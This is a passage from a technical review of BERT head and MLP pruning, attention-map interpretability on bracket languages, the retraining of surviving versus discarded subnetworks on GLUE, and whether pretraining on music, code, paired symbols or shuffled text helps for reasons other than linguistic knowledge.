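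The tasks also require different things. A model translating into Russian has to find a verb's subject to choose the right verb ending. In the subtitle data, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% in the WMT data. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because subjects vary more in subtitles. About half of them are "I", "we" or "you", while 91% of subjects in WMT are in the third person, so a model can often guess the ending without finding the subject. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, heads specialise in a relation when that improves performance on the task, and finding subjects does little to help a model classify film reviews.

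Heads that survive pruning on a narrow task can have functions that are easy to describe. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes language models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In the late layers of one model, most surviving heads attended to "Mary" at the point of prediction, and others attended to the repeated name "John". Based on a measure of each head's direct effect on the output, the heads attending to "Mary" could promote the right name, and those attending to "John" could suppress the wrong one. GLUE tasks mix many kinds of sentence, so the heads they need may not have such simple functions.

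Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, propose that the studies' findings differ because the studies define importance differently. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's heads one at a time, the most important head in each layer did not tend to be interpretable on most tasks. They left the other heads unchanged, as did Michel and colleagues and Prasanna and colleagues when pruning, while Voita and colleagues let the other heads adapt. Wen and colleagues conjecture that pruning tends to leave interpretable heads when the remaining heads can adapt, but reveals little connection between importance and interpretability when they can't.

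They see advantages in both approaches. Training never prepares a model to lose a head, so the damage from switching one off may reflect the sudden disruption more than the head's usefulness. But if the remaining heads change a great deal while adapting, they no longer correspond to the heads of the original model. In the translation model, for example, roles moved between heads. Its last few heads show what a small encoder learns to do, which may differ from how the full encoder worked.

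The fixed approach is therefore more relevant to how BERT solves GLUE, because the hypothesis is about the model as it is after fine-tuning.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, tested whether letting a model adapt during pruning changes how many heads it needs. They used BERT-base on MNLI and a German-to-English translation model, and pruned each after training, as Michel and colleagues did, and during training, as Voita and colleagues did. Pruning during training worked better on both tasks, so the advantage isn't limited to translation. Their own method learns an importance value for each head and keeps exactly the number of heads the user specifies. With over 90% of its heads removed, BERT still reached about 80% accuracy on MNLI.

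That leaves at most 14 heads, far fewer than the about 32 (22%) that Prasanna and colleagues had to keep on average when they pruned only heads. Such a small set would allow a much sharper test of the linguistic hypothesis. Scoring those heads on grammatical relations, with and without adaptation, would also show whether Wen and colleagues' conjecture holds for BERT.

### Solving a grammatical task without readable attention

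Wen and colleagues' main results address a more basic question, whether a model's attention maps must reveal a grammar it has mastered. They studied artificial languages made of brackets, called Dyck languages. In a valid string, every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The interpretable solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, and earlier researchers had found such heads.

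Such a head isn't necessary. Suppose the first layer computes each bracket's type and nesting depth, and a head in the second layer attends equally to every token. Each combination of type and depth has its own coordinate. An opening bracket adds 1 to its coordinate, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. For the string "[()()", this gives the following.

| Bracket | Coordinate for "[" at depth 1 | Coordinate for "(" at depth 2 |
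|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 0 | -1 |
| ( | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 0 | -1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0 |

The matched pairs cancel, leaving only the square bracket. From this, the next MLP can compute that the next closing bracket must be "]". The attention map is completely flat because the grammatical information is in the vectors that the head averages.

Wen and colleagues proved a general version for models with two layers whose first layer passes on only type and depth. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its match, and let $q$ and $q'$ be its vectors for any two closing brackets that might do the attending. The balance condition is

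$$(o-c)^{\top}\,W_K^{\top}W_Q\,(q-q')=0$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices from which the head computes its attention. In words, the head may prefer an opening bracket to its match, but the strength of that preference has to be the same wherever the head attends from. If so, the attention weights of the two brackets always stand in the same ratio, and the model can scale their vectors so that they cancel.

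Under mild assumptions, a model has to satisfy this condition to predict as well as possible on strings of every length. Inserting the same matched pair into a string repeatedly doesn't change the right prediction. But if the pair's two contributions didn't cancel, their sum would grow with each copy until it outweighed the contribution of the bracket that is still open. Conversely, when the condition holds and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, one can choose the rest of the model so that the whole model predicts perfectly.

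A flat attention map satisfies the condition, and so do a great many irregular ones. Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for models that are nearly optimal on strings of limited length. In that version, a matched pair can have some effect, but the effect must shrink as the strings get longer.

These solutions also occur in practice. Wen and colleagues trained small models with one head per layer, and every model reached at least 97% accuracy. Most of their attention maps didn't single out the unmatched bracket. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24 with one way of encoding these. Training can therefore produce similar maps when a model's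 design restricts the possible solutions, but BERT's design allows many.

An attention map that is easy to interpret can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads clearly attended to closing brackets, although this doesn't help with copying. The model didn't need attention for this task, because the residual connections carry every token forward unchanged.

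The flat map matters for the pattern test because Prasanna and colleagues describe the block pattern as uniform attention over a sentence. If a head solves a purely grammatical task by averaging, their classifier would probably label it a block head, and so one without linguistic content. Block patterns were among those overrepresented in super-survivors. The share of heterogeneous maps therefore can't serve as an upper bound on the share of heads that handle grammar, though this doesn't show that BERT's block heads do.

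Wen and colleagues' other theorem uses pruning to make a similar point about weights. It starts from a Transformer (BERT's type of network) with $L$ layers and weights that aren't too large. With high probability, a wider Transformer with $4L$ layers and random weights can be turned into a close approximation of the first just by setting some of its weights to zero. Half of its layers do the approximating, and the other half merely pass their input along. These idle layers can be at any depth, so any weight matrix one inspects could belong to one of them. Two models that behave quite differently can therefore be identical in that matrix.

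The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them, and it applies to inspecting a single matrix. BERT's weights are far from random, and the heads Clark and colleagues identified do track particular relations. Wen and colleagues accept that interpretable patterns can emerge and that researchers can work out how a particular model functions by studying its parts together.

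*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) does this for pairs of heads without using attention maps. Each head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the model's 768-dimensional space. The paper measures how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the one a later head reads from. Many of the largest overlaps were between heads that earlier research had found to cooperate on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. A large overlap shows that one head could readily pass information to another, but it doesn't show what that information is.

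## How well do the discarded components perform after retraining?

Retraining the components that pruning removes tests the linguistic hypothesis without relying on attention maps, which are an uncertain guide to why a component survives. If a task depends on knowledge found only in the surviving components, the removed ones should do badly on it even after retraining. Prasanna and colleagues found much smaller differences in performance than the hypothesis predicts, partly because of how they built the comparison.

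### Good, random and bad subnetworks

Each fine-tuned model yields three subnetworks of the same size for comparison. The good subnetwork consists of the components that survived pruning, and the random one is drawn from the whole model. The bad subnetwork starts with the components that pruning removed. These are usually too few to reach the required size, so randomly chosen survivors make up the difference.

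Each subnetwork gets two scores. The "pruned" score measures how well the fine-tuned model performs with all components outside the subnetwork switched off. The "retrained" score measures what the subnetwork can learn without those components. To get it, the researchers reset the subnetwork to its pretrained weights, initialize the classifier with the same seed as before, and fine-tune on the task again with the other components off.

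| Task | Full BERT | Good, pruned | Random, pruned | Bad, pruned | Good, retrained | Random, retrained | Bad, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
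| Average of eight tasks | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Averaged across the GLUE tasks except WNLI, good subnetworks beat bad ones by about 23 points before retraining. Retraining cuts the gap to 6 or 7 points, and random subnetworks end up within 3 points of good ones. On MNLI, all three kinds of subnetwork do equally well.

These scores are averages of five runs, and some of the runs probably failed. Random subnetworks on CoLA average 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.23, which matches four runs at 0.52 and one at zero. If so, a typical random subnetwork did as well on CoLA as a good one. The good subnetworks on STS-B have the same standard deviation, and a failed run would explain why their score fell after retraining.

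Prasanna and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor match between the model and the classifier's starting values. Their evidence is that good subnetworks, which they select for one particular seed, have the most consistent pruned scores. But pruning stops when the score approaches 90% of full BERT's, so the scores of good subnetworks would hardly vary even if the seed made no difference.

Too little training doesn't explain the bad subnetworks' lower scores. When Prasanna and colleagues trained them for six passes through the data instead of three, the average score (including WNLI) stayed at 0.68.

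### Bad subnetworks under magnitude pruning

The results for magnitude pruning are very different. After retraining, the good subnetworks nearly match full BERT, as Chen and colleagues also found. But the bad subnetworks score only 0.62 on MNLI, 0.61 on QNLI, 0.08 on STS-B and 0.02 on CoLA. Random subnetworks score between the two on most tasks, with 0.76 on MNLI and 0.16 on CoLA.

The bad subnetworks from magnitude pruning may score low simply because their heads and MLPs are damaged, so the scores don't establish that magnitude pruning is better at finding the parts that hold linguistic knowledge. A bad subnetwork from structured pruning consists of whole heads and MLPs, each of which still computes what it learned to compute in pretraining. A bad subnetwork from magnitude pruning contains only the smallest weights from every head and MLP, so probably none of these components works as it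 did before.

*Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) describes a method that chooses which weights to keep by how well the remaining model still does BERT's pretraining task. The resulting subnetworks do better overall on later tasks than those from magnitude pruning. How well a subnetwork learns a new task therefore seems to depend on how much of the pretrained model's behaviour it keeps.

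The two methods also differ in how much the bad subnetworks overlap with the good ones. Magnitude pruning keeps about 41% of the weights on MNLI, so a bad subnetwork of that size can consist entirely of discarded weights. Structured pruning keeps more than half of the model on most tasks, so its bad subnetworks have to include many good components.

### Simpler models and a BERT without pretraining

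A score of 0.80 on MNLI is hard to interpret without knowing what a weaker model would get. Prasanna and colleagues compared the retrained bad subnetworks with two kinds of weaker model. The first kind comes from the GLUE baselines, which include a BiLSTM and a word-average model (CBoW). The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, starting from GloVe vectors, where each word has one fixed vector regardless of context. CBoW averages such vectors, so it ignores word order.

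The other is BERT with random weights instead of pretrained ones. The researchers randomly pruned it to the size of a bad subnetwork, then trained it on each task.

| Task | Constant answer | Random-weight BERT, pruned | Word average | BiLSTM with GloVe | Bad, magnitude | Bad, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| MNLI | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
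| MRPC | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| QNLI | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| QQP | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SST-2 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| STS-B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

(Two CoLA scores in the paper's version of this table appear to be misprints. It gives 0.46 for the word average and 0.24 for magnitude pruning, but only 0.046 and 0.024 fit the averages it reports.)

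The bad subnetworks from structured pruning score 0.67 on average, about the same as the BiLSTM's 0.66, but the gap varies widely by task. The bad subnetworks are 23 points ahead on CoLA and 14 on MNLI, and 10 or 11 behind on MRPC and STS-B. The comparison favours the BiLSTM because Wang and colleagues reported the best of three runs for their baselines, while the bad subnetworks' scores are averages that include any failures.

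The random-weight BERT scores 15 points lower on average than the bad subnetworks, so even the components that pruning removes benefit a great deal from pretraining. The gap is largest on STS-B (46 points) and CoLA (40 points). There is no gap on MRPC, because both models only match the score of always giving the same answer.

Kovaleva and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a full-sized BERT from random weights. Its scores, with pretrained BERT's in parentheses, were 61.0% (78.6%) on MNLI, 80.5% (92%) on SST-2, and 2.9 (82.7) on STS-B. The pruned version does about as well on MNLI and SST-2, so without pretraining the extra components hardly help. Training from random weights is also erratic. On QQP, the full-sized model never identified a duplicate correctly, while the pruned one scored 0.78.

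Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that pretrained BERT contains linguistic knowledge that helps on GLUE. Their comparison shows that pretraining helps, but this might also be because pretrained weights are easier to fine-tune.

Prasanna and colleagues ask whether the bad subnetworks succeed because they too contain linguistic knowledge, or because GLUE is easy enough for any sufficiently large model. They think the second explanation is more likely, since the good subnetworks were unstable and not especially linguistic. Their random-weight BERT is evidence against applying that explanation to all of GLUE. It gets within 3 points of the bad subnetworks on QQP and 7 on SST-2, but scores zero on CoLA.

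### How much of a bad subnetwork is discarded components

A bad subnetwork's score tells us less about discarded components than it seems to. Suppose that 86 of the 144 heads are good. That leaves 58, so a bad subnetwork of 86 heads has to borrow 28 good ones, or a third of its heads. In general, if pruning keeps $k$ of $N$ components and $k$ is more than half of $N$, the bad subnetwork borrows

$$k-(N-k)=2k-N$$

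The overlap is worse for MLPs because pruning keeps a larger share of them. If nine of the 12 survive, a bad subnetwork with nine MLPs must include the three discarded ones and six of the survivors. Each MLP has as many weights as 24 heads, so in this example 57% of the bad subnetwork's weights belong to good components.

The overlap also differs between tasks. If each bad subnetwork has as many heads and as many MLPs as the good one, about 77% of its weights on CoLA would come from good components, since the good subnetworks there average 92 heads and 10.8 MLPs. On STS-B, where they average 77 heads and 7.4 MLPs, the share would be about 30%. Because the overlap on CoLA is so high, the bad subnetworks' score of 0.41 on that task is poor evidence that the discarded components encode much about grammar.

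A random subnetwork of 86 heads also includes, on average, 51 of the 86 heads in the good subnetwork. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that these shared heads may be enough to explain why random subnetworks do so well.

### Retraining only the super-survivors

Prasanna and colleagues repeated the test with only the super-survivors for each task, because a smaller subnetwork leaves more discarded components to choose from. In this version, the bad subnetworks consist of the components least likely to survive, and the random ones come from the remaining components.

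Super-survivors can't do the tasks without retraining. They score 0.34 on MNLI, where always giving the same answer scores 0.35. The scores after retraining are as follows.

| Task | Super-survivors' share of weights | Constant answer | Super-survivors | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 46% | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| MNLI | 26% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MRPC | 24% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
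| QNLI | 28% | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| QQP | 18% | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| RTE | 12% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SST-2 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| STS-B | 10% | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Prasanna and colleagues stress that the bad and random subnetworks do nearly as well as the super-survivors on six of the nine tasks. They conclude that the super-survivors survive for some reason other than encoding unique linguistic information that GLUE requires.

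Three of those six matches carry little information. On MRPC, RTE and WNLI, none of the subnetworks does much better than a constant answer, so they perform alike mainly because they all learned very little. Among the other six tasks, the choice of components makes almost no difference on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, but a large difference on CoLA, QNLI and STS-B. Three out of six is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than six out of nine.

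The amount of training data may explain part of the split. MNLI, QQP and SST-2 have large training sets, which may be enough for almost any part of pretrained BERT to learn the task. CoLA and STS-B have small ones, so a subnetwork trained on them depends more on what its components learned in pretraining. QNLI doesn't fit this pattern, because it has more examples than SST-2 but still shows a large gap.

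On QNLI, the position of the components may also matter. The five MLPs that survived every run are in layers 5 to 9. Of the 17 heads that never survived, 11 are in layers 10 and 11. During pretraining, heads in these late layers learned to work on vectors that all the earlier layers had revised. In a bad subnetwork, most of that processing is missing, so these heads could do badly whatever knowledge they hold.

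### Whether the gap on CoLA points to grammar

The hypothesis should do best on CoLA, where the super-survivors beat the bad subnetwork by 36 points. This gap might look like evidence that particular components encode grammatical knowledge.

The gap on STS-B is much larger, at 67 points, and grammar is unlikely to be the reason. The word-average model ignores word order and still scores 0.70. The bad subnetwork scores 0.13, about the same as a BERT with random weights, so it fails at something much simpler than grammar. Whatever causes that failure could lower the CoLA score too.

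The CoLA comparison has a further problem, because the good and bad subnetworks can't be the same size without overlapping. Nine of the 12 MLPs are super-survivors, which leaves only three for the bad and random subnetworks together. All the remaining heads and MLPs combined have fewer weights than the super-survivors. The bad subnetwork therefore either was smaller than the good one or contained some of the same MLPs, and Prasanna and colleagues don't say which. If it was smaller, the performance gap may partly reflect its size.

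Grammar could still play a role in CoLA performance. A better test would match subnetworks by layer as well as size. It would then check whether the bad subnetwork's performance drops most on sentences whose errors involve a relation that the super-survivors track, such as subject-verb agreement.

### Redundant components or insensitive scores

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that random subnetworks succeed either because most components are redundant or because the importance scores are too insensitive to detect real differences between components.

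One way to separate these is to ignore importance scores. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) switched off randomly chosen heads in BERT-base but kept all the MLPs. They then fine-tuned the rest for ten passes through the data and averaged the results of three random draws. They used only four GLUE tasks, leaving out CoLA, STS-B, MRPC, RTE and WNLI because results on those tend to be noisy.

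| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 91.22 | 91.66 | 92.88 |
| 50% | 83.02 | 90.90 | 90.04 | 92.00 |
| 70% | 80.40 | 89.83 | 86.85 | 90.86 |
| 90% | 75.08 | 87.44 | 81.80 | 87.11 |

Removing a random half of the heads lowers performance by 0.9 points on average. With that many heads left, even a perfect importance score could do little better than random choice, so insensitive scores can't be the main reason random choices work. Redundancy among heads is a better explanation on these tasks.

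The same may not hold for MLPs. On QNLI, the random subnetworks in the pruning study kept 59% of the heads and 73% of the MLPs and scored 84% after retraining. Budhraja and colleagues kept 60% of the heads and every MLP and got 90.4%. They also trained for longer and tuned the settings for each task, but the missing MLPs are a likely cause of much of the difference.

Budhraja and colleagues also removed all the heads from whole layers. Neither removing top layers nor removing bottom layers was consistently worse. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing middle layers hurt performance more than removing the same number of layers split between the top and bottom. This might look like evidence that the tasks need syntax, since syntax is easiest to detect in the middle layers.

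However, the middle layers are also consecutive, and removing their heads leaves a long stretch in which no information passes between tokens, so it is fairer to compare them with an equally long stretch elsewhere. Without the heads of the middle six layers, BERT scored 80.1% on MNLI, compared with 81.0% without those of the top six and 79.3% without those of the bottom six. On QNLI, the three results were within half a point of each other. Removing the heads of the middle six layers did clearly more damage only on SST-2, and that difference disappeared when Budhraja and colleagues removed the heads of eight layers.

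Budhraja and colleagues removed half of the heads from translation models and then trained the models further. One model lost heads mainly from the layers where Voita and colleagues had found important, specialised heads, and it scored 29.35 BLEU. Another lost heads mainly from the other layers and scored 29.01. The full model scored 29.09, so removing heads from the supposedly important layers did not lower the score. But Budhraja and colleagues chose heads only by layer, so they may have left many of the specialised heads in place.

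Budhraja and colleagues looked for heads that compensate for the removed ones, and found that fine-tuning changed the remaining heads by similar amounts in every layer. This suggests that the adjustment is widely spread, though a small change in a few weights can still change a head's function.

Heads can be redundant in this sense without being copies of each other. If they were copies, random subnetworks should do well without retraining, but they score only 0.64 on MNLI before retraining and 0.79 after. Part of the initial drop may come from suddenly removing the other components, and retraining may also change what the remaining ones do.

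Which heads are kept matters more when few remain. With 90% of the heads removed at random, BERT's accuracy on MNLI falls to 75%. Li and colleagues, whose method learns which heads to keep, still reached about 80% with over 90% removed. The two studies train their models differently, but the gap suggests that some heads are more useful than others and that a good method can find them. The super-survivors' lead on QNLI and STS-B also suggests that the importance scores partly reflect how useful the heads are.

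The importance scores may be the wrong measure for this purpose because they estimate how much removing a component would hurt a finished model's performance, not how well the remaining components would learn. *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) describes a procedure that partly addresses this problem. It uses the same scores to make subnetworks of several sizes, retrains each from the pretrained weights, and selects the one with the best validation score. However, the scores still determine which components each subnetwork contains.

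A more direct test would be to rebuild the good and bad subnetworks using a different score, such as the attribution score from *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020). If the bad subnetworks still caught up with the good ones after retraining, insensitive scores would be a much less plausible explanation.

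## Could pretraining help for reasons other than knowledge of language?

Even the components that pruning removes do much better on GLUE with pretrained weights than with random ones. One explanation is that knowledge of language is spread throughout BERT. Prasanna and colleagues suggest another explanation, that pretraining may just give the weights starting values from which training on almost any task goes well. They ask whether pretraining on something other than language could have the same effect.

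A result by Chen and colleagues suggests that pretraining could help for reasons other than knowledge of language. When they shuffled BERT's pretrained weights, BERT did worse, but still better than with random weights. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys most of what they compute, so at least some of the benefit seems unrelated to knowledge of language.

### Wide and narrow valleys

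Each setting of a model's weights gives some loss on the training examples. With only two weights, one could draw this as a landscape, with the weights as the position and the loss as the height. Training moves downhill and stops near the bottom of a valley, called an optimum. The landscape for new sentences differs slightly from the one for the training sentences, so the valley may be in a slightly different place. A small shift barely raises the loss if the valley is wide, but it can leave the model partway up the slope if the valley is narrow.

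Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, drew such landscapes for BERT-large on MNLI, RTE, SST-2 and MRPC. They computed the loss $\mathcal{J}$ on a flat slice through the space of weights:

$$f(\alpha,\beta)=\mathcal{J}(\theta_0+\alpha\,\delta_1+\beta\,\delta_2)$$

$\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $\delta_1$ is the total change to them during training, and $\delta_2$ is the change from fine-tuning on a different dataset, rescaled to the length of $\delta_1$. So training starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0). They sampled 40 values between -4 and 4 on each axis and kept the classifier fixed at its final weights. They repeated this with a network of the same design that started from random weights.

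The loss valleys looked much wider for pretrained BERT, and its loss fell smoothly from start to end. The path from random weights was rougher and crossed a ridge on MRPC. A model trained from scratch could reach a similar training loss but made more errors on new sentences. Pretrained BERT also stayed in its valley when fine-tuned on MRPC for 20 more passes through the data.

These plots are suggestive, but they don't quantify width, and each shows only two directions out of more than 300 million. The scale of the two-dimensional plots may also make the fine-tuned optima look wider. One unit on an axis is the distance that training moved the weights, and fine-tuning probably moves them much less than training from scratch does. Hao and colleagues normalised the scale for their one-dimensional curves, and the fine-tuned optima still looked flatter.

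In another experiment, they reset a third of the fine-tuned model's 24 layers to their pretrained weights. Resetting the lowest eight layers lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, and raised MNLI accuracy from 86.5% to 86.7%. Resetting the top eight lowered MNLI accuracy to 32.9%, which is about chance for three labels. So for these tasks, the lower layers work nearly as well with their pretrained weights as with their fine-tuned ones. Pretraining therefore gives those layers more than a good starting point for fine-tuning, though what they compute need not be grammatical.

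Still, optimisation matters apart from knowledge of language. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) compares failed and successful runs on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. All runs start with the same pretrained weights, and so with the same knowledge, but the failed ones end in a different region of the loss surface, where the training loss is higher. The paper attributes this mainly to vanishing gradients, which are too small to move the weights to a better solution.

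However, knowledge of language could also produce a wide valley. If the pretrained weights already link verbs to their objects, fine-tuning may have little left to change, so the loss could fall smoothly. Separating the explanations requires pretraining on data that can't teach a model the language of the task.

### Music, code and paired symbols

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one word at a time. They trained each network to predict the next symbol in one kind of data, then froze everything except its word vectors, which they adapted to Spanish. They then measured the network's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, on new Spanish text.

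| Pretraining data | Tokens (millions) | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 100 | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 100 | 493 |
| Piano music | 23 | 256 |
| Paired symbols, nested | 100 | 171 |
| Paired symbols, not nested | 100 | 170 |
| Java code without comments | 9.5 | 139 |
| English | 100 | 85 |
| Spanish | 100 | 52 |

The paired data consist of symbols that each occur twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. In the nested version the pairs never cross, which gives the data a hierarchical structure like that of sentences, but this nesting made no difference.

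Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the relative sizes of the gaps change when they are measured in loss. Pretraining on music closes 29% of the gap in loss between pretraining on random words with Spanish frequencies and pretraining on real Spanish. Paired symbols close 47%, code 56% and English 78%.

Prasanna and colleagues cite the music result in support of the optimisation explanation, but it fits better with the idea that pretraining teaches a network something directly useful for language. The networks were frozen, so their weights couldn't serve as a starting point for further learning. They must have already learned something from music or code that helped with Spanish, such as which earlier symbols to take into account. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), a later study of pretraining on music, gives a similar explanation: the attention weights that a model carries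 over from music already track long-distance relations.

Spanish word prediction is also quite different from GLUE. In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) used GLUE itself. They pretrained a small RoBERTa, with 8 layers and 41 million parameters, to fill in hidden tokens in artificial data made up of about 100 million number tokens. Before fine-tuning, they assigned each number's vector to an unrelated English token, so no word meanings could carry over from pretraining. They fine-tuned the whole model on six GLUE tasks, leaving out CoLA, RTE and WNLI because their results are unstable.

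The table gives the score without pretraining, then the points gained from each kind of pretraining data. Kannada is an Indian language that puts the verb after the object.

| Task | No pretraining | Random numbers | Pairs | Nested pairs | Kannada | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 18.6 | -1.3 | +58.5 | +43.4 | +55.0 | +65.1 |
| QNLI | 62.1 | -1.7 | +16.0 | +17.3 | +14.7 | +22.4 |
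| MRPC | 70.6 | +1.4 | +7.5 | +3.2 | +8.5 | +11.3 |
| MNLI | 62.1 | +0.9 | +4.1 | +6.3 | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| QQP | 77.6 | -0.1 | +2.2 | +3.3 | +4.2 | +7.0 |
| SST-2 | 82.2 | -0.3 | -1.1 | -1.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| Average gain | | -0.2 | +14.5 | +12.0 | +14.7 | +20.5 |

Pretraining on pairs of numbers helped as much as pretraining on a human language other than English. But the average gain depends heavily on STS-B. Without that task, pretraining on the pairs adds 5.7 points, while pretraining on English adds 11.5.

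The average gain also grew with the distance between the two members of a pair, from 7.2 points when they were always adjacent to 13.5 points when they could be up to six places apart.

Such data plausibly help because they teach a model to compare tokens. To fill in a hidden number, the model has to find the visible number that lacks a partner. Comparing tokens is useful for STS-B, QNLI and MRPC, where shared words are a strong clue, but not for SST-2, where a model has to know that "dull" is negative. Matching identical tokens can't be the whole explanation, though. Chiang and Lee also built sequences from shuffled blocks of consecutive numbers, with few repeats. With blocks of 64, these raised the average by 12.4 points, so learning to gather information from many distant tokens seems to help in itself.

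The resulting skill can be shallow. Chiang and Lee tested their QNLI models by using each question as its own answer. A question doesn't answer itself, so the right label is always "no". The model pretrained on English got 64.8% right, the Kannada model 8.6% and the nested-pairs model 1.0%, although the nested-pairs model scored 79.4% on ordinary QNLI. It had apparently learned to say "yes" when the question and answer share words. Pretraining on artificial data didn't prevent this habit, but it didn't cause it either, since a model without pretraining got only 0.1% right.

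One negative result favours the optimisation explanation. Pretraining no longer helped when Chiang and Lee gave the English tokens new random vectors instead of those learned for the numbers during pretraining. The learned vectors contained no information about English, so they must have helped for some other reason, perhaps because the layers had adapted to vectors of that general form.

### Heads that learn brackets and then process English

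In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside a model that learns an artificial language before English. They trained a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, for 500 steps on artificial strings and then for 10,000 steps on about 665 million tokens of English web pages.

The most efficient artificial language had 64 types of brackets. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, so "([)]" was valid. Models trained on this language before English reached a loss of 3.741, compared with 3.780 for models that began directly with English. Replacing the bracket training with 500 extra steps on English gave 3.754. Replacing it with 500 steps on random numbers gave 3.798, which is worse than beginning directly with English. With a billion parameters, a model that began with brackets needed 33%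 fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

After the bracket training, Hu and colleagues also searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved the model's ability to predict brackets. Once the model had learned English, they kept only these heads and replaced each other head's output with its average. The model predicted English and judged grammar better with these heads than with a random half or the half that the search had rejected. English training had therefore reused heads that first formed during the bracket training, although the full model still did better than either half.

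The grammar test was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other isn't, such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan". About 27% of the examples depend on morphology, the forms of words. Keeping only the bracket heads reduced accuracy on these far more than on syntax and meaning, which makes sense, since brackets have no word forms to learn. But bracket training did improve the full model's morphology scores. So the benefit wasn't limited to the heads that formed on brackets, and a better starting point is a reasonable explanation for the improvement in morphology.

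The effect on grammar was small. Overall accuracy on BLiMP rose from 71.0% to 71.8%, which is within the variation between runs, and accuracy fell on some types of sentence. Hu and colleagues didn't test GLUE.

### English with the words in the wrong order

Artificial data remove meaning along with grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that none stayed in its original position. A model can still learn from such text that "waiter" and "restaurant" tend to occur together. In a further control, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which removes this information too.

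All models were then fine-tuned on sentences in normal order. The table gives Matthews correlation for CoLA and accuracy for the other tasks. In PAWS, which isn't part of GLUE, models judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning, so they should need word order to do well.

| Task | Random weights | Word frequencies only | Shuffled sentences | Normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
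| QNLI | 62.2 | 66.9 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 53.0 | 53.7 | 68.5 | 73.6 |
| QQP | 81.5 | 85.6 | about 91 | 91.3 |
| SST-2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| MRPC | 70.3 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| MNLI | 65.7 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| CoLA | 8.1 | 0.9 | 31.1 | 52.5 |
| PAWS | 56.6 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, the shuffled model is only 3.3 points behind on average, while the model that saw only word frequencies is 18 points behind. Most of what pretraining adds on these tasks can therefore be learned from which words occur together in a sentence.

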